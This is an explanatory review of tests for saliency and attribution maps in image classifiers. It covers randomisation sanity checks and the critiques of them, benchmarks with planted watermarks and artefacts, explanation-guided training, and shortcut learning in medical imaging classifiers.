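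## Tests that randomise the network or its labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers and checked whether the heat map for the same picture changed. Deletion tests instead change the picture and keep the network. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a method draws the same map for it as for a trained network, the map cannot show what the trained network learned.

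### The two tests

The first test randomises the weights:

1. Compute the map for the trained network.
2. Give the last layer random weights and compute the map again.
3. Work down through the network, randomising one more layer each time, until no trained weights remain.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

Adebayo and colleagues also randomised single layers while leaving the others as they were. They randomised Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 steps.

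In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95 percent of them. This network has to memorise its training images and can only guess on new ones. They compared its maps with those of a normally trained network on the same test images. They give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If a network trained on these produces the same map as one trained on the real diagnoses, the map explains nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

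They measured similarity in four ways. Two were rank correlations between the pixel scores, one using signed scores and the other using absolute values. The third was SSIM, which compares the patterns in small patches of two images, and the fourth compared the directions of edges. All four are close to 0 when one of the maps is random noise.

| Method | Result when the weights became random |
|---|---|
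| Gradient | The map changed |
| Grad-CAM | The map changed, but SSIM stayed high |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | The object stayed visible, but the signs of the scores changed |
| Guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | The map did not change |

Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the result by a Grad-CAM map. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that these two methods fail the randomisation tests, while gradients and Grad-CAM pass.

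The results for some of the other methods depend on the measure. For Integrated Gradients, the correlation of signed values fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, but the correlation of absolute values stayed high. A viewer could still make out the photographed bird in the map.

The result for guided backpropagation was also partly due to a programming error. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) report in *When Explanations Lie* that a bug kept the method's maps identical even when the early layers were random. In their own experiments, the maps still did not change when only the last layer was random. This is a serious fault in the method, because the last layer determines which class gets the highest score.

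### Why some maps hardly change

Nie and Zhang (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the picture, regardless of what the network decides. For example, a picture might have two pixels, the first with a brightness of 1 and the second with a brightness of 0. Four hidden units respond to the picture, with weights (2, 1), (2, −1), (1, 1) and (1, −1) for the two pixels. The "horse" score adds the first two units and subtracts the other two, while the "car" score does the reverse.

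| | Horse | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | (4, 0) | (2, 0) |

The gradient correctly shows that brightening the first pixel favours "horse" and counts against "car". Guided backpropagation leaves out the units that a score subtracts. Its maps for "horse" and "car" are identical once they are rescaled for display, and both look like the picture.

The same thing happens in larger networks because a ReLU unit is active only if its weights match the picture to some extent, so adding up many active units' weights roughly reproduces the picture. The ordinary gradient adds some units' weights and subtracts others, which cancels much of the resemblance. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, prove this for a network with one large hidden layer of random weights that are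 equally likely to point in any direction. They argue that a similar process in deeper networks explains the behaviour of several related methods.

Zheng and colleagues suggest reading the maps as showing which information from the picture the network uses, instead of as importance scores. In a trained VGG16, the maps lost background details such as leaves and branches but kept the outline of a bird. However, part of a picture can persist through many layers without affecting the score of the class in question, just as a layer can encode a bar's colour even when the classifier ignores that colour.

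Some versions of LRP fail for a different reason. One common version passes back only positive contributions, and Sixt and colleagues show that this gradually erases the difference between classes. Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes 70 percent of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 30 percent to the other unit in the layer below. An explanation of "horse" starts with all the relevance on the first unit, and an explanation of "car" starts with all of it on the second. After one layer, the first unit has 70 percent of the relevance for "horse" and 30 percent for "car". After five layers, those shares are 50.5 and 49.5 percent, so the two maps are almost the same.

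Sixt and colleagues confirmed this on 200 images with VGG-16 and ResNet-50. The SSIM between the map for the correct class and the map for a randomly chosen class was very close to 1 for the methods with this problem, and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the others. Most pictures in the standard datasets contain only one kind of object, so people rarely notice that the map would be the same for another class.

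Negative scores prevent this convergence. The version of LRP that is equivalent to gradient times input keeps them and does not converge. Neither does DeepLIFT, which passes back differences between the picture and a reference picture. When Sixt and colleagues stopped DeepLIFT's positive and negative scores from mixing, it converged too. A popular compromise uses the version of LRP that keeps negative scores, but only in the final layers. On VGG-16, this made the maps change when the weights were randomised, but mainly in how strongly they highlighted regions rather than in which details they highlighted.

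Methods that multiply by the input have a simpler weakness. They always give black pixels a score of zero, so a white digit on a black background stays visible even if the gradient is random. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying images by random numbers instead of gradients.

Even the plain gradient can outline objects when the network is untrained. In a network with one convolutional filter followed by ReLUs and a sum, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which nearby units are active. Within an area of even colour, the pattern of active units is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the pattern changes, and so does the gradient. Adebayo and colleagues found that the output of an ordinary edge detector looks strikingly similar to some saliency maps. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, add that edges attract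 people's attention, so these maps tend to match what people expect whether or not they reflect the model.

### A map can stay the same because it is right

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the outcome also depends on the task. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a trained network has to use it and a random network has little else to respond to. A correct map could therefore highlight the digit for both. The same applies to the label test, since a network that memorises random labels also needs the digits to tell the pictures apart.

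They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use different parts of the picture from a random one:

- **Half digits.** They deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to recognise which pictures were incomplete.
- **Digits and shapes.** They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the addition, both with 99 percent accuracy.
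- **Pairs of photographs.** They put two ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon. Only one of them determined the label. A ResNet18 reached about 77 percent accuracy.

Guided backpropagation passed all three tests. For the espresso and the baboon, its map for a random network covered both photographs, but its map for the trained network covered only the espresso. The plain gradient did equally well. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the weight test gives no reason to prefer one method to the other, and that it may be too weak to distinguish between methods at all.

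Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by looking at examples and did not report similarity scores, but the differences they describe are large. Their results are compatible with those of Sixt and colleagues. Yona and Greenfeld compared networks whose early and middle layers could differ, whereas Sixt and colleagues kept those layers and changed only the last ones, or the class being explained. A method that depends on the early layers but ignores the last can therefore pass Yona and Greenfeld's test and fail the one by Sixt and colleagues.

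A failure on one task therefore doesn't prove that a method always ignores the weights. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) interprets such a failure as evidence that the network's architecture alone can produce a convincing map for that method and task.

### Noise scores well, and random layers preserve a lot

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, accept that a map should change when the model changes. Their objection is to ranking methods by how much the map changes. SSIM is a product of two factors, and one of them is

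(2 × covariance of the two maps + C) / (variance of the first + variance of the second + C)

where C is a small constant. If two maps are unrelated, their covariance is zero and the whole fraction is close to zero. A method that returned fresh random noise every time would thus get an almost perfect result. Gradient maps of deep networks are noisy, which helps them on this test. Grad-CAM's smooth maps have the opposite problem, which may be why their SSIM stayed high.

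Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should not change completely when only the top layers are random, for three reasons:

- If the lower layers do not respond to a pixel, no layer above them can. A patch of grass that had no effect before still has none.
- Units with large activations usually keep their influence. Suppose one group of units is ten times as active as another group of the same size, and both feed into a unit with random weights. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, the chance that the weak group contributes at least as much is only about 3 percent.
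- Many networks have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of a ResNet-34, the scores of its 1,000 classes stayed strongly correlated with the original ones. The network had hardly changed, so a faithful map shouldn't have changed much either.

They found that deletion tests gave almost the opposite ranking. They blurred the 30 regions that each method scored highest, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs and three networks. The class score fell substantially more when the regions were chosen by guided backpropagation or several versions of LRP than when they were chosen by gradients, gradient times input or Integrated Gradients.

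Doing well on deletion tests doesn't vindicate guided backpropagation, because an edge detector can do well on them too. To explain both results, Zheng and colleagues suggest that guided backpropagation gives high scores to pixels that activate many units, so removing them disrupts the network whichever class the map was supposed to explain. The conflict does show that neither test is enough to choose a method.

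### Revised versions of the weight test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to correct these faults with two new versions of the test. The first reduces the advantage of noisy methods by averaging the maps of 50 slightly altered copies of each picture before comparing them. It also randomises the network from the bottom up, so that trained lower layers cannot pass their patterns on. Averaging made the gradient methods look worse and hardly affected guided backpropagation. The largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

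The second version doesn't compare the two maps pixel by pixel. It randomises the whole network and measures how much more disordered the map becomes:

score = (entropy after − entropy before) / entropy before

Entropy is high when a map's values are spread evenly over their range and low when most of them are similar. Random noise has the same entropy before and after randomisation, so it scores about 0 instead of ranking first. The ranking of the methods changed a lot, and guided backpropagation moved ahead of the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. No method was best on all networks and datasets.

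This score doesn't measure whether the highlight moves, because entropy doesn't depend on where the values are. If randomising the network moved the highlight from the horse to the sky without changing the values themselves, the score would be 0, as if the map had not changed.

Hedström and colleagues also scored the tests' reliability on a scale where 1 is perfect. A reliable test should give similar results after tiny changes to the pictures or the network, and different results after large ones. The original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69. The new versions usually did better, but often only slightly, and none scored above 0.74.

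The maps from every method they tested changed at least somewhat when they randomised the network, so all the methods pass if the test is only whether the map depends on the weights. This includes guided backpropagation, although Sarpong and Commey still listed it in 2026 as an example of a method that fails.

These experiments used convolutional networks and a few simpler ones, so their rankings may not hold for vision transformers. The argument that a faithful map should change only partly probably applies to transformers too, since they also have skip connections. But the explanation of guided backpropagation depends on ReLUs, which most transformers don't use.

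### What a pass or a failure can establish

A failure is strong evidence against a method when the network's output has changed and a correct map would have to change too. Guided backpropagation and the positive version of LRP fail this way when they give nearly the same map for two different classes. They are therefore unsuitable for explaining why a network chose "horse" over "car", even if their maps look sharp.

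A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure. A method could seed a random number generator with the network's weights and output the resulting noise as its map. The map would change completely whenever any weight changed, so the method would pass every version of the test that compares maps directly. But the map would contain no information about which features the network relies on.

Comparing a trained network with a random one also doesn't show whether a method can distinguish two trained networks that rely on different features, which is the comparison that matters most for finding shortcuts. One accurate network may rely on the horse and another on the watermark. Both differ greatly from a random network, so a method could pass the test on both while highlighting the horse each time. To detect this error, researchers need trained networks whose important features they already know.

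## Tests with planted features

Researchers can test attribution maps by adding a known feature to the training images. If they put a watermark on every picture of one class and arrange the labels so that nothing else in the pictures predicts them, a network that classifies new pictures correctly must be using the watermark, and a map that leaves it out is wrong. If they instead put the watermark on half of the pictures in every class, it carries no information about the label, and a map that highlights it may be marking a feature the network doesn't use.

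False alarms are harder to establish than omissions because a network's score can respond to a feature that doesn't help it, as the toy horse detector's score responds to contrast. A network can also use an uninformative feature as a suppressor. So researchers need to check separately what the network does when they remove the planted feature.

### Objects pasted into scenes

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang and Kim, 2019) introduced BAM, an early benchmark of this kind. Yang and Kim cut objects out of one dataset and pasted them at random positions into scenes from another, so a dog might appear in a bedroom or a cornfield. BAM has 1,000 pictures for each combination of ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, so the object carries no information about the scene.

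Yang and Kim trained one ResNet50 to name the object and another to name the scene. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from over 90 percent to about 10 percent, which is guessing. The scene network became slightly more accurate. They then scored attribution methods in three ways:

- **Model contrast** is the average attribution to the object in the object network, minus the same average in the scene network.
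- **Input dependence** is the share of pictures in which the scene network's map gives the object less attribution than the scenery it covers.
- **Input independence** uses a dog-shaped patch that an optimiser adjusts until adding it barely changes the network's class scores. The measure is the share of pictures in which adding the patch changes the attribution to that region by less than 10 percent.

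TCAV and Grad-CAM had the best model contrast. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on input dependence. On input independence, most methods other than these two gave the dog much more attribution than the original scenery in over 80 percent of the pictures. But the gradient had low model contrast, so the best method depends on which property is being tested.

Yang and Kim also varied how useful the planted feature was. They pasted dogs into one of the ten scene classes, then into two, and so on up to all ten, and trained a scene network each time. When only the bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dogs lowered accuracy on them from 97 to 78 percent. When every class had dogs, accuracy fell only from 95 to 93 percent. The scores TCAV and Grad-CAM gave the dog followed this change closely, while guided backpropagation kept outlining the dog. Unlike a randomisation test, this test compares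 well-trained networks that differ mainly in how much they rely on the dog.

The input independence measure is harder to interpret because Yang and Kim kept only positive attributions. Suppose the dog's head adds 3 to a class score and its legs subtract 3. Adding the dog then leaves the score unchanged, but a faithful map of positive attributions would still highlight the head. The optimiser searches for patches with no net effect, so it may well find patches whose parts cancel in this way.

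### A digit beside an uninformative block

BlockMNIST, a dataset that Shah, Jain and Netrapalli introduced in 2021, shows how a gradient can correctly measure a model's sensitivity and still highlight the wrong part of a picture. Each picture has two blocks in random order, one containing a handwritten digit and the other an uninformative pattern. In normally trained networks, the gradient highlighted both blocks.

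Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage. The network has to recognise digits in either position, so its score could change if the uninformative block looked more like a digit. The gradient measures this possible change, even though that block contains no digit in this picture. When the digit was always in the same position, the gradient highlighted only the digit.

"Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?" also tests gradients on ordinary images, using DiffROAR. This method keeps either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked pixels, trains a new network on each version of the images and compares the accuracies. Gradients from normally trained networks could fail badly, while gradients from networks trained to resist small adversarial changes passed. Like ROAR, the test measures which pixels are informative to a new network, so a gradient that fails it may still describe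 the original network's sensitivity correctly.

### Labels that only an artefact predicts

A network may also ignore a planted feature. In a 2020 test, Adebayo and colleagues placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched the class perfectly, and expected a correct map to highlight only the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, trained a network on the same data and found that it was accurate with the animal alone, the background alone, or both, so a map that highlights the dog could be right.

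To force a network to use the planted feature, Zhou and colleagues weaken everything else. In a task with two classes, they keep each picture's label with probability r and flip it otherwise. They then add an artefact, such as a watermark, to the pictures whose new label is positive. Without using the artefact, no network can have an expected accuracy above

max(r, 1 − r)

With r = 0.5 the labels are random, so a network that gets 95 percent of new pictures right must rely on the artefact.

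Zhou and colleagues used photographs of easily confused birds, such as two species of tern, and planted five kinds of artefact: a watermark, a blurred border, a darkened centre, a stripe of shifted colours and a stripe of noise. Of 100 networks trained with random labels, 70 reached an accuracy above 95 percent. For these 70, they calculated the share of the total absolute attribution that fell on the region the artefact could change. They expected it to be close to 100 percent.

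None of the five methods tested came consistently close. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69 percent of its attribution on regions that covered 40 percent of the image, where a random map would place 40 percent. Per pixel, these regions received more than three times as much attribution as the rest of the image. That is a real signal, but almost a third of the attribution still fell elsewhere.

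SHAP's success also depended on the artefact. SHAP's attribution to watermarks rose as expected as the networks became more accurate during training, but most other combinations of method and artefact showed a weak or noisy trend. No method reliably found faint artefacts, which people are most likely to miss by eye.

Expecting nearly 100 percent of the attribution to fall on the artefact may be too strict for methods that explain the output. Even when high accuracy proves that the network relies on the artefact, the rest of the picture may still affect the score. A brighter background could raise the network's confidence from 0.97 to 0.99 without changing any decision. Small amounts of noise over 60 percent of a picture can also add up to a large share of the absolute attribution.

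Zhou and colleagues ran another test with values of r from 0.5 to 1, which makes the birds themselves increasingly useful. They used Shapley values to work out how much credit the artefact should get for a perfectly accurate network. Accuracy is 0.5 with no features, 1 with the artefact, and at most r with only the rest of the picture. Averaged over both orders of adding the two, the artefact contributes at least

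½ × [(1 − 0.5) + (1 − r)] = ½ × (1.5 − r)

The total gain is 0.5, so the artefact's share is at least 1.5 − r. With r = 0.8, it should get at least 70 percent. SHAP followed this pattern for watermarks but not for the other artefacts. However, these Shapley values divide up accuracy, as SAGE divides up the loss, whereas SHAP maps divide up the output for one picture, so the two need not agree.

### When the absence of a feature is the evidence

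In these experiments, only the positive pictures have the artefact. A network can recognise a negative picture by the lack of a watermark, so a correct map should highlight the place where the watermark would have been. If positive pictures have a watermark at the top and negative ones at the bottom, the network may use only the top edge. A map that highlights the empty top edge of a negative picture could then be correct, but a test that counts only attribution to the visible watermark would mark it as wrong.

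Zhou and colleagues avoid this error by counting every region that any version of the artefact could change. They found that the methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. One reason is that LIME and similar methods hide parts of the picture, which can remove a watermark but can't easily add one. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network may also default to "negative" when it detects no watermark, without using any particular place as evidence.

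### Networks with hand-set weights

A network that has to use a planted object may still use only part of it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, trained a network on synthetic pictures with informative objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100 percent accuracy on the training pictures but used only the objects at the edge. An attribution map that ignored the centre would have been faithful to the network, but it would have been marked incomplete if compared with the designed features.

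Zhang and colleagues therefore set the weights by hand. Their main network identifies the most common colour among several coloured patches on a dark grey background. For whole-number brightness values, a few ReLU units can detect whether a colour channel x has exactly the value N:

above(i) = ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

match(N) = ReLU(above(N − 1) − above(N))

The result is 1 if x = N and 0 otherwise. The network adds the matches for red, green and blue, subtracts 2 and applies another ReLU, so a pixel counts only if all three channels match. Later layers count the pixels of each colour, so every pixel in the patches affects the final result equally.

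Several methods passed or failed depending on their settings. Integrated Gradients failed with a black baseline but passed with the true background colour, a slightly lighter shade (brightness 20 out of 255). Occlusion also needed the true background colour. LIME failed with one algorithm for dividing the picture into segments and passed with another. DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP, found the relevant pixels but often got the direction of their effect wrong. Grad-CAM passed when Zhang and colleagues looked only for evidence in favour of the class and blurred the correct map to match Grad-CAM's low resolution.

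The calculation may be correct even when Integrated Gradients fails with a black baseline. To imitate how trained networks react to unfamiliar images, Zhang and colleagues made the network respond unpredictably to colours outside its fixed list. Changing the background from black to dark grey can therefore change the output, and Integrated Gradients would include that change. The map would then show something other than what the user wanted to know, and the user of an ordinary network has no list of colours to consult.

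Zhang and colleagues used the same network to check whether insertion and deletion tests rank attribution methods correctly. They compared each test's ranking of the methods with a ranking based on how well each method's map matched the correct one. Without the unpredictable response to new colours, the rank correlation was 0.42 for insertion and 0.61 for deletion. With it, the correlations fell to 0.02 and 0.47, so unfamiliar images can make an insertion score almost useless for choosing a method.

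The advantage of a hand-built network is that we know what it uses. But a network that responds to a colour only when it matches almost exactly is unlike most trained networks. The results therefore show that a method can fail, but not how often it will fail in practice.

Other benchmarks use trained networks but restrict what they can learn. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) put circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books, with the same range of backgrounds for every class. The networks reached about 99 percent accuracy, so they must have used the shapes. But a network could recognise a triangle by its corners, and a map that highlighted only the corners would match the full outline poorly.

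FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds, lets researchers remove parts such as beaks or wings and measure how a network's output changes. One of its scores is the correlation between these changes and the importance that an explanation assigns to each part. This compares the explanation with the network's measured behavior rather than with an assumption about what the network learned, but it covers only parts that the designers chose.

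### Watermarks on cats and dogs

None of these studies directly compares networks for which the same watermark is a shortcut, uninformative or completely new. Clark and colleagues did this in February 2026 with 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. They made three versions of the training data:

- **Class-linked:** 80 percent of the dogs and 20 percent of the cats had a translucent white watermark.
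- **Balanced:** half of the dogs and half of the cats had it.
- **Absent:** no picture had it.

They trained small convolutional networks on each version, with five random splits of the data and five random starts per split, and tested them on all three kinds of data. The table shows the average AUROC.

| Training data | Tested on class-linked | Tested on balanced | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
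| Class-linked | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Absent | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks trained on class-linked data relied on the watermark, since their AUROC fell by 0.13 when it no longer predicted the class. The networks trained on balanced data performed equally well in all three tests. If attributions reveal shortcuts, the attribution maps of these two groups should differ.

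Clark and colleagues computed maps for the same test pictures with and without the watermark, using deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and two versions of LRP. They measured the attribution to the watermark's area as

relative importance = (average absolute attribution per watermark pixel) / (average per pixel in the whole picture)

This ratio was about 1 for pictures without a watermark. It was about 2 for watermarked pictures, whichever data the network had been trained on. The next table shows how much of the variation in this ratio each factor explains.

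| Method | Watermark in the test picture | Class-linked or balanced training | All three kinds of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 45% | 2% | 31% |
| Integrated Gradients | 64% | 2% | 11% |
| Gradient SHAP | 63% | 2% | 10% |
| LRP-ε | 67% | 3% | 8% |
| LRP-αβ | 54% | 3% | 15% |

The last two columns differ because the watermark received the most attribution in networks trained without watermarks. Its attribution was almost the same whether it was a shortcut or uninformative. An edge detector, which does not use the network, also gave the watermark's area more weight when the watermark was present. Clark and colleagues had seen attribution maps resemble edge detection in XAI-TRIS, their earlier benchmark of synthetic images with known informative features.

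They conclude that a feature's attribution depends mainly on its visual prominence rather than on what the network has learned. To separate the effect of brightness from that of edges, they repeated the experiment with inverted pixel values, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black. The pictures looked the same and the networks performed about equally well, but Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε gave the watermark's area less attribution when the watermark was present. Integrated Gradients did the same for two of the three kinds of training, while deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the area more.

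A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. In the class-linked version, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. Networks trained on this version had an AUROC of 0.97 on similar data but only 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the class. Every method except deconvolution gave the lightness values more attribution in bright pictures and less in dark ones, whatever the training data. Deconvolution came closer to the desired behaviour because it gave lightness more attribution in both darkened and brightened pictures, and only in the networks for which lightness was a shortcut.

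### How far the watermark result goes

These results are strong evidence that a highlighted watermark does not prove that the model uses a shortcut, at least with these five methods. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the same LRP settings in part of their work, but their conclusion about the horse watermark is secure because they also added and removed the watermark. The claim that attributions depend little on the network is less certain.

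The networks trained without watermarks had an AUROC of 0.90 on clean pictures, 0.87 when half of the pictures had a watermark and 0.85 when most of the watermarks were on dogs. The watermark therefore changed their scores, probably by making pictures look somewhat more like cats on average. A sensitivity map should highlight a feature that changes the scores, even if the network never learned anything about it, so high attribution to the watermark in these networks may be partly correct.

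The pixels in the watermark area may matter to the balanced networks too, since these networks may use the watermark as a suppressor. Their steady AUROC shows that adding the watermark doesn't reduce their performance, but not that they ignore the area. A more decisive test would compare each attribution map with the change in that network's output when the watermark is added. The paired test pictures make this possible, but the analysis compares attributions only with the presence of the watermark and the type of training.

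The choice of baseline can also explain the result with inverted colours, without any fault in the method. Gradient SHAP used a baseline of zero, which is black in the usual encoding and white in the inverted one. Replacing a white watermark with the baseline therefore changes the pixels a lot in the usual encoding and very little in the inverted one. Each map may correctly show the effect of its own replacement. But a reader of the map wants to know what happens when the watermark is gone and the fur is visible, and neither baseline shows that.

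This explanation does not easily account for the maps of pictures without a watermark, which gave the area where the watermark would have been about as much attribution as the average pixel. The watermark was always in the same place, so a network trained on class-linked data could also use its absence as evidence for "cat". The maps should then have given that area extra attribution. As in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, the methods largely failed to show evidence that consisted of the absence of a feature.

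The percentages also depend on the design. Clark and colleagues compared pictures with and without a watermark, the largest possible difference between test pictures, but linked the watermark only moderately to class in the training data. If every dog and no cat in the training set had the watermark, the percentage attributed to the training data might have been larger. All five methods gave the class-linked networks slightly higher attributions on average, so averages over many pictures might distinguish two networks that single maps cannot tell apart. This would require a comparison network trained on balanced data, as in OSCAR.

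Finally, the study used one small architecture for each task and did not test Grad-CAM, occlusion or LIME. Grad-CAM was among the best methods at telling BAM's networks apart, and occlusion directly measures a change in output. The study leaves open whether these methods would separate a shortcut from a harmless watermark.

### Finding a shortcut that nobody has named

People who plant a watermark know where to look for it. In 2022, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether explanations also help when the user doesn't know what the shortcut is. They planted signals such as text tags and blurred backgrounds so that some networks verifiably relied on them, and trained other networks on normal data. They then asked three questions about each method:

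- Does it highlight the signal in a network that relies on it?
- On pictures without the signal, do the explanations of the two networks differ enough to cause concern?
- When a normal network sees the signal, does its explanation wrongly resemble that of a network that relies on it?

The methods could help someone who already suspected a visible signal, but they were ineffective when the signal was unknown, especially if it was hard to see, like the blur. Attribution methods also indicated reliance on signals that the normal networks did not use, as Clark and colleagues also found later. A person who doesn't know about the shortcut may examine only ordinary pictures, which contain nothing to highlight. A blurred background also has no outline, so a map that highlights it could be mistaken for evidence that the network uses the scenery.

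A bright marker in a fixed corner is much easier to find. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel trained networks to recognise clothing in pictures with a coloured square in the upper left corner. In the most extreme version, the square's colour matched the class 95 percent of the time. The networks relied heavily on the square, and the researchers report that explanations could identify it. This is close to the best case for a saliency map, because the square's position is known, it strongly affects accuracy, and it covers nothing useful.

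A map that finds the square in such a network might also highlight a square that doesn't matter, so a test has to check for both. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) put a patch of random pixels, unrelated to the class, in the upper left corner of every CIFAR-10 training picture. The patch covered about a tenth of the picture. Gradient maps highlighted parts of it, and most of the other methods gave it a noticeable share of the attribution. DeepLIFT and the researchers' own method gave it the least.

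The gradient maps that Kim, Seo and colleagues call untruthful may correctly show the network's sensitivity. For their numerical comparison, they used the same random patch in every picture. Training with an unchanging patch does not teach a network to ignore changes to it, so the network's score may respond to them. The maps are misleading only if someone reads them as evidence that the patch helps the network recognise the class.

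Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a method before using it to interpret a real network, by training a similar network that must use a known feature and checking that the method finds it. The tests with corner patches and with cats and dogs suggest adding a second network, trained on data in which the feature is visible but uninformative. If the two networks' maps look the same, the method can't be used to identify that kind of shortcut.

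### Training a network to produce better maps

If maps showed what a network relies on, improving the maps during training might also improve the network. Explanation-guided training attempts this by adding a second term to the loss:

total loss = classification loss + λ × (mismatch between the map and a human-drawn mask)

The number λ sets how much weight the maps get. Dembinsky and colleagues tested the idea with pictures of clothing pasted onto photographs, using the outline of the clothing as the mask. They planted three shortcuts: the coloured square, a type of background that matched the class, and a tint over the whole picture.

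Some versions used the mask to constrain the attribution map, either by penalising attribution outside the clothing or by training the map to match the mask. Others used it to change the training pictures. The most successful of these also trained the network on pictures that showed only the clothing.

To test the result, they gave each network pictures in which the shortcut no longer predicted the class. They also measured

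foreground preference = accuracy with only the clothing − accuracy with only the shortcut

Constraining the maps increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points. Training on the clothing alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points on average and made the networks rely more on the clothing, though it improved the maps less. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose λ by accuracy on the same test data, but all the methods had this advantage, so it doesn't explain the difference between them.

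A simple function shows how a map can improve while reliance stays the same. Let c be the colour of the square, with 0 for blue and 1 for red, and suppose it contributes

3c² − 2c³

to a class score. Changing the square from blue to red raises the score by 1. But the slope is 6c − 6c², which is zero for both colours, so a gradient map of any training picture gives the square no attribution. Training that penalises gradients outside the clothing can reward this solution. Dembinsky and colleagues used gradients to guide the training, and the improvement carried over better to other gradient methods than to occlusion, LIME or SHAP.

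Training on the clothing alone worked best for the square and for backgrounds that strongly predicted the class, because masking everything else removes these shortcuts completely. It worked less well for the tint, which also covers the clothing and so remains in every masked picture.

The researchers also checked whether the new maps were more faithful, by changing pixels in order of attribution and observing the output. Neither approach reliably increased faithfulness. For one network with the strongest coloured-square shortcut, combining all the techniques improved accuracy, made the network rely more on the clothing and moved the maps towards it, but lowered the maps' faithfulness scores. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps had moved further towards the clothing than the network had. The original maps looked worse because they highlighted the square, which the original network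 was actually using.

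## Evidence from medical image classifiers

Medicine is the main real-world test of saliency maps because medical images contain many shortcuts, experts can outline the region that should matter, and vendors offer the maps to doctors as assurance. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, the paper that introduced OSCAR, lists documented shortcuts such as the hospital that took an X-ray, the maker of an MRI scanner, chest drains and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. Ink marks in skin photographs are another shortcut and can cause harm. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which surgical markings raised a certified network's melanoma scores. The network's specificity, the share of harmless lesions that it cleared, fell from 84.1 to 45.8 percent.

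Comparing heat maps with experts' outlines of lesions shows whether the maps mark the lesions, but not whether the classifier uses them. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) point out that a map can miss the lesion because the classifier uses a shortcut that the map correctly shows, because the classifier uses the lesion but the map is wrong, or because both are at fault. When a map does mark a tumour, a doctor still can't conclude from the map alone that the classifier recognised it, since a method that highlights every bright spot would mark many tumours even if the classifier relied on text in the corner of the image.

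### COVID-19 classifiers that recognised the source of an X-ray

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that accurately detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. Their 408 positive X-rays came from scientific publications and websites, while the negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two sources therefore predicted the label perfectly.

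The saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the left and right markers, arrows, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't routinely use these regions to look for COVID-19, but the regions differed between the two sources, partly because patients were positioned differently.

DeGrave and colleagues then edited the X-rays. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 changed in the expected direction, and by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the shoulder region to the top edge of the image, where it tended to be in the positive images, also raised the odds. These tests confirm that the networks were sensitive to markers and positioning, but they don't measure how much the networks' accuracy depended on these features.

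In external tests on X-rays from Spanish hospitals, the networks lost half of their performance. Simpler networks also lost performance, as did the networks when an X-ray counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, so the loss is unlikely to come from overly complex networks or a different definition of the disease. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the other dataset, although all the Spanish hospitals were in one region.

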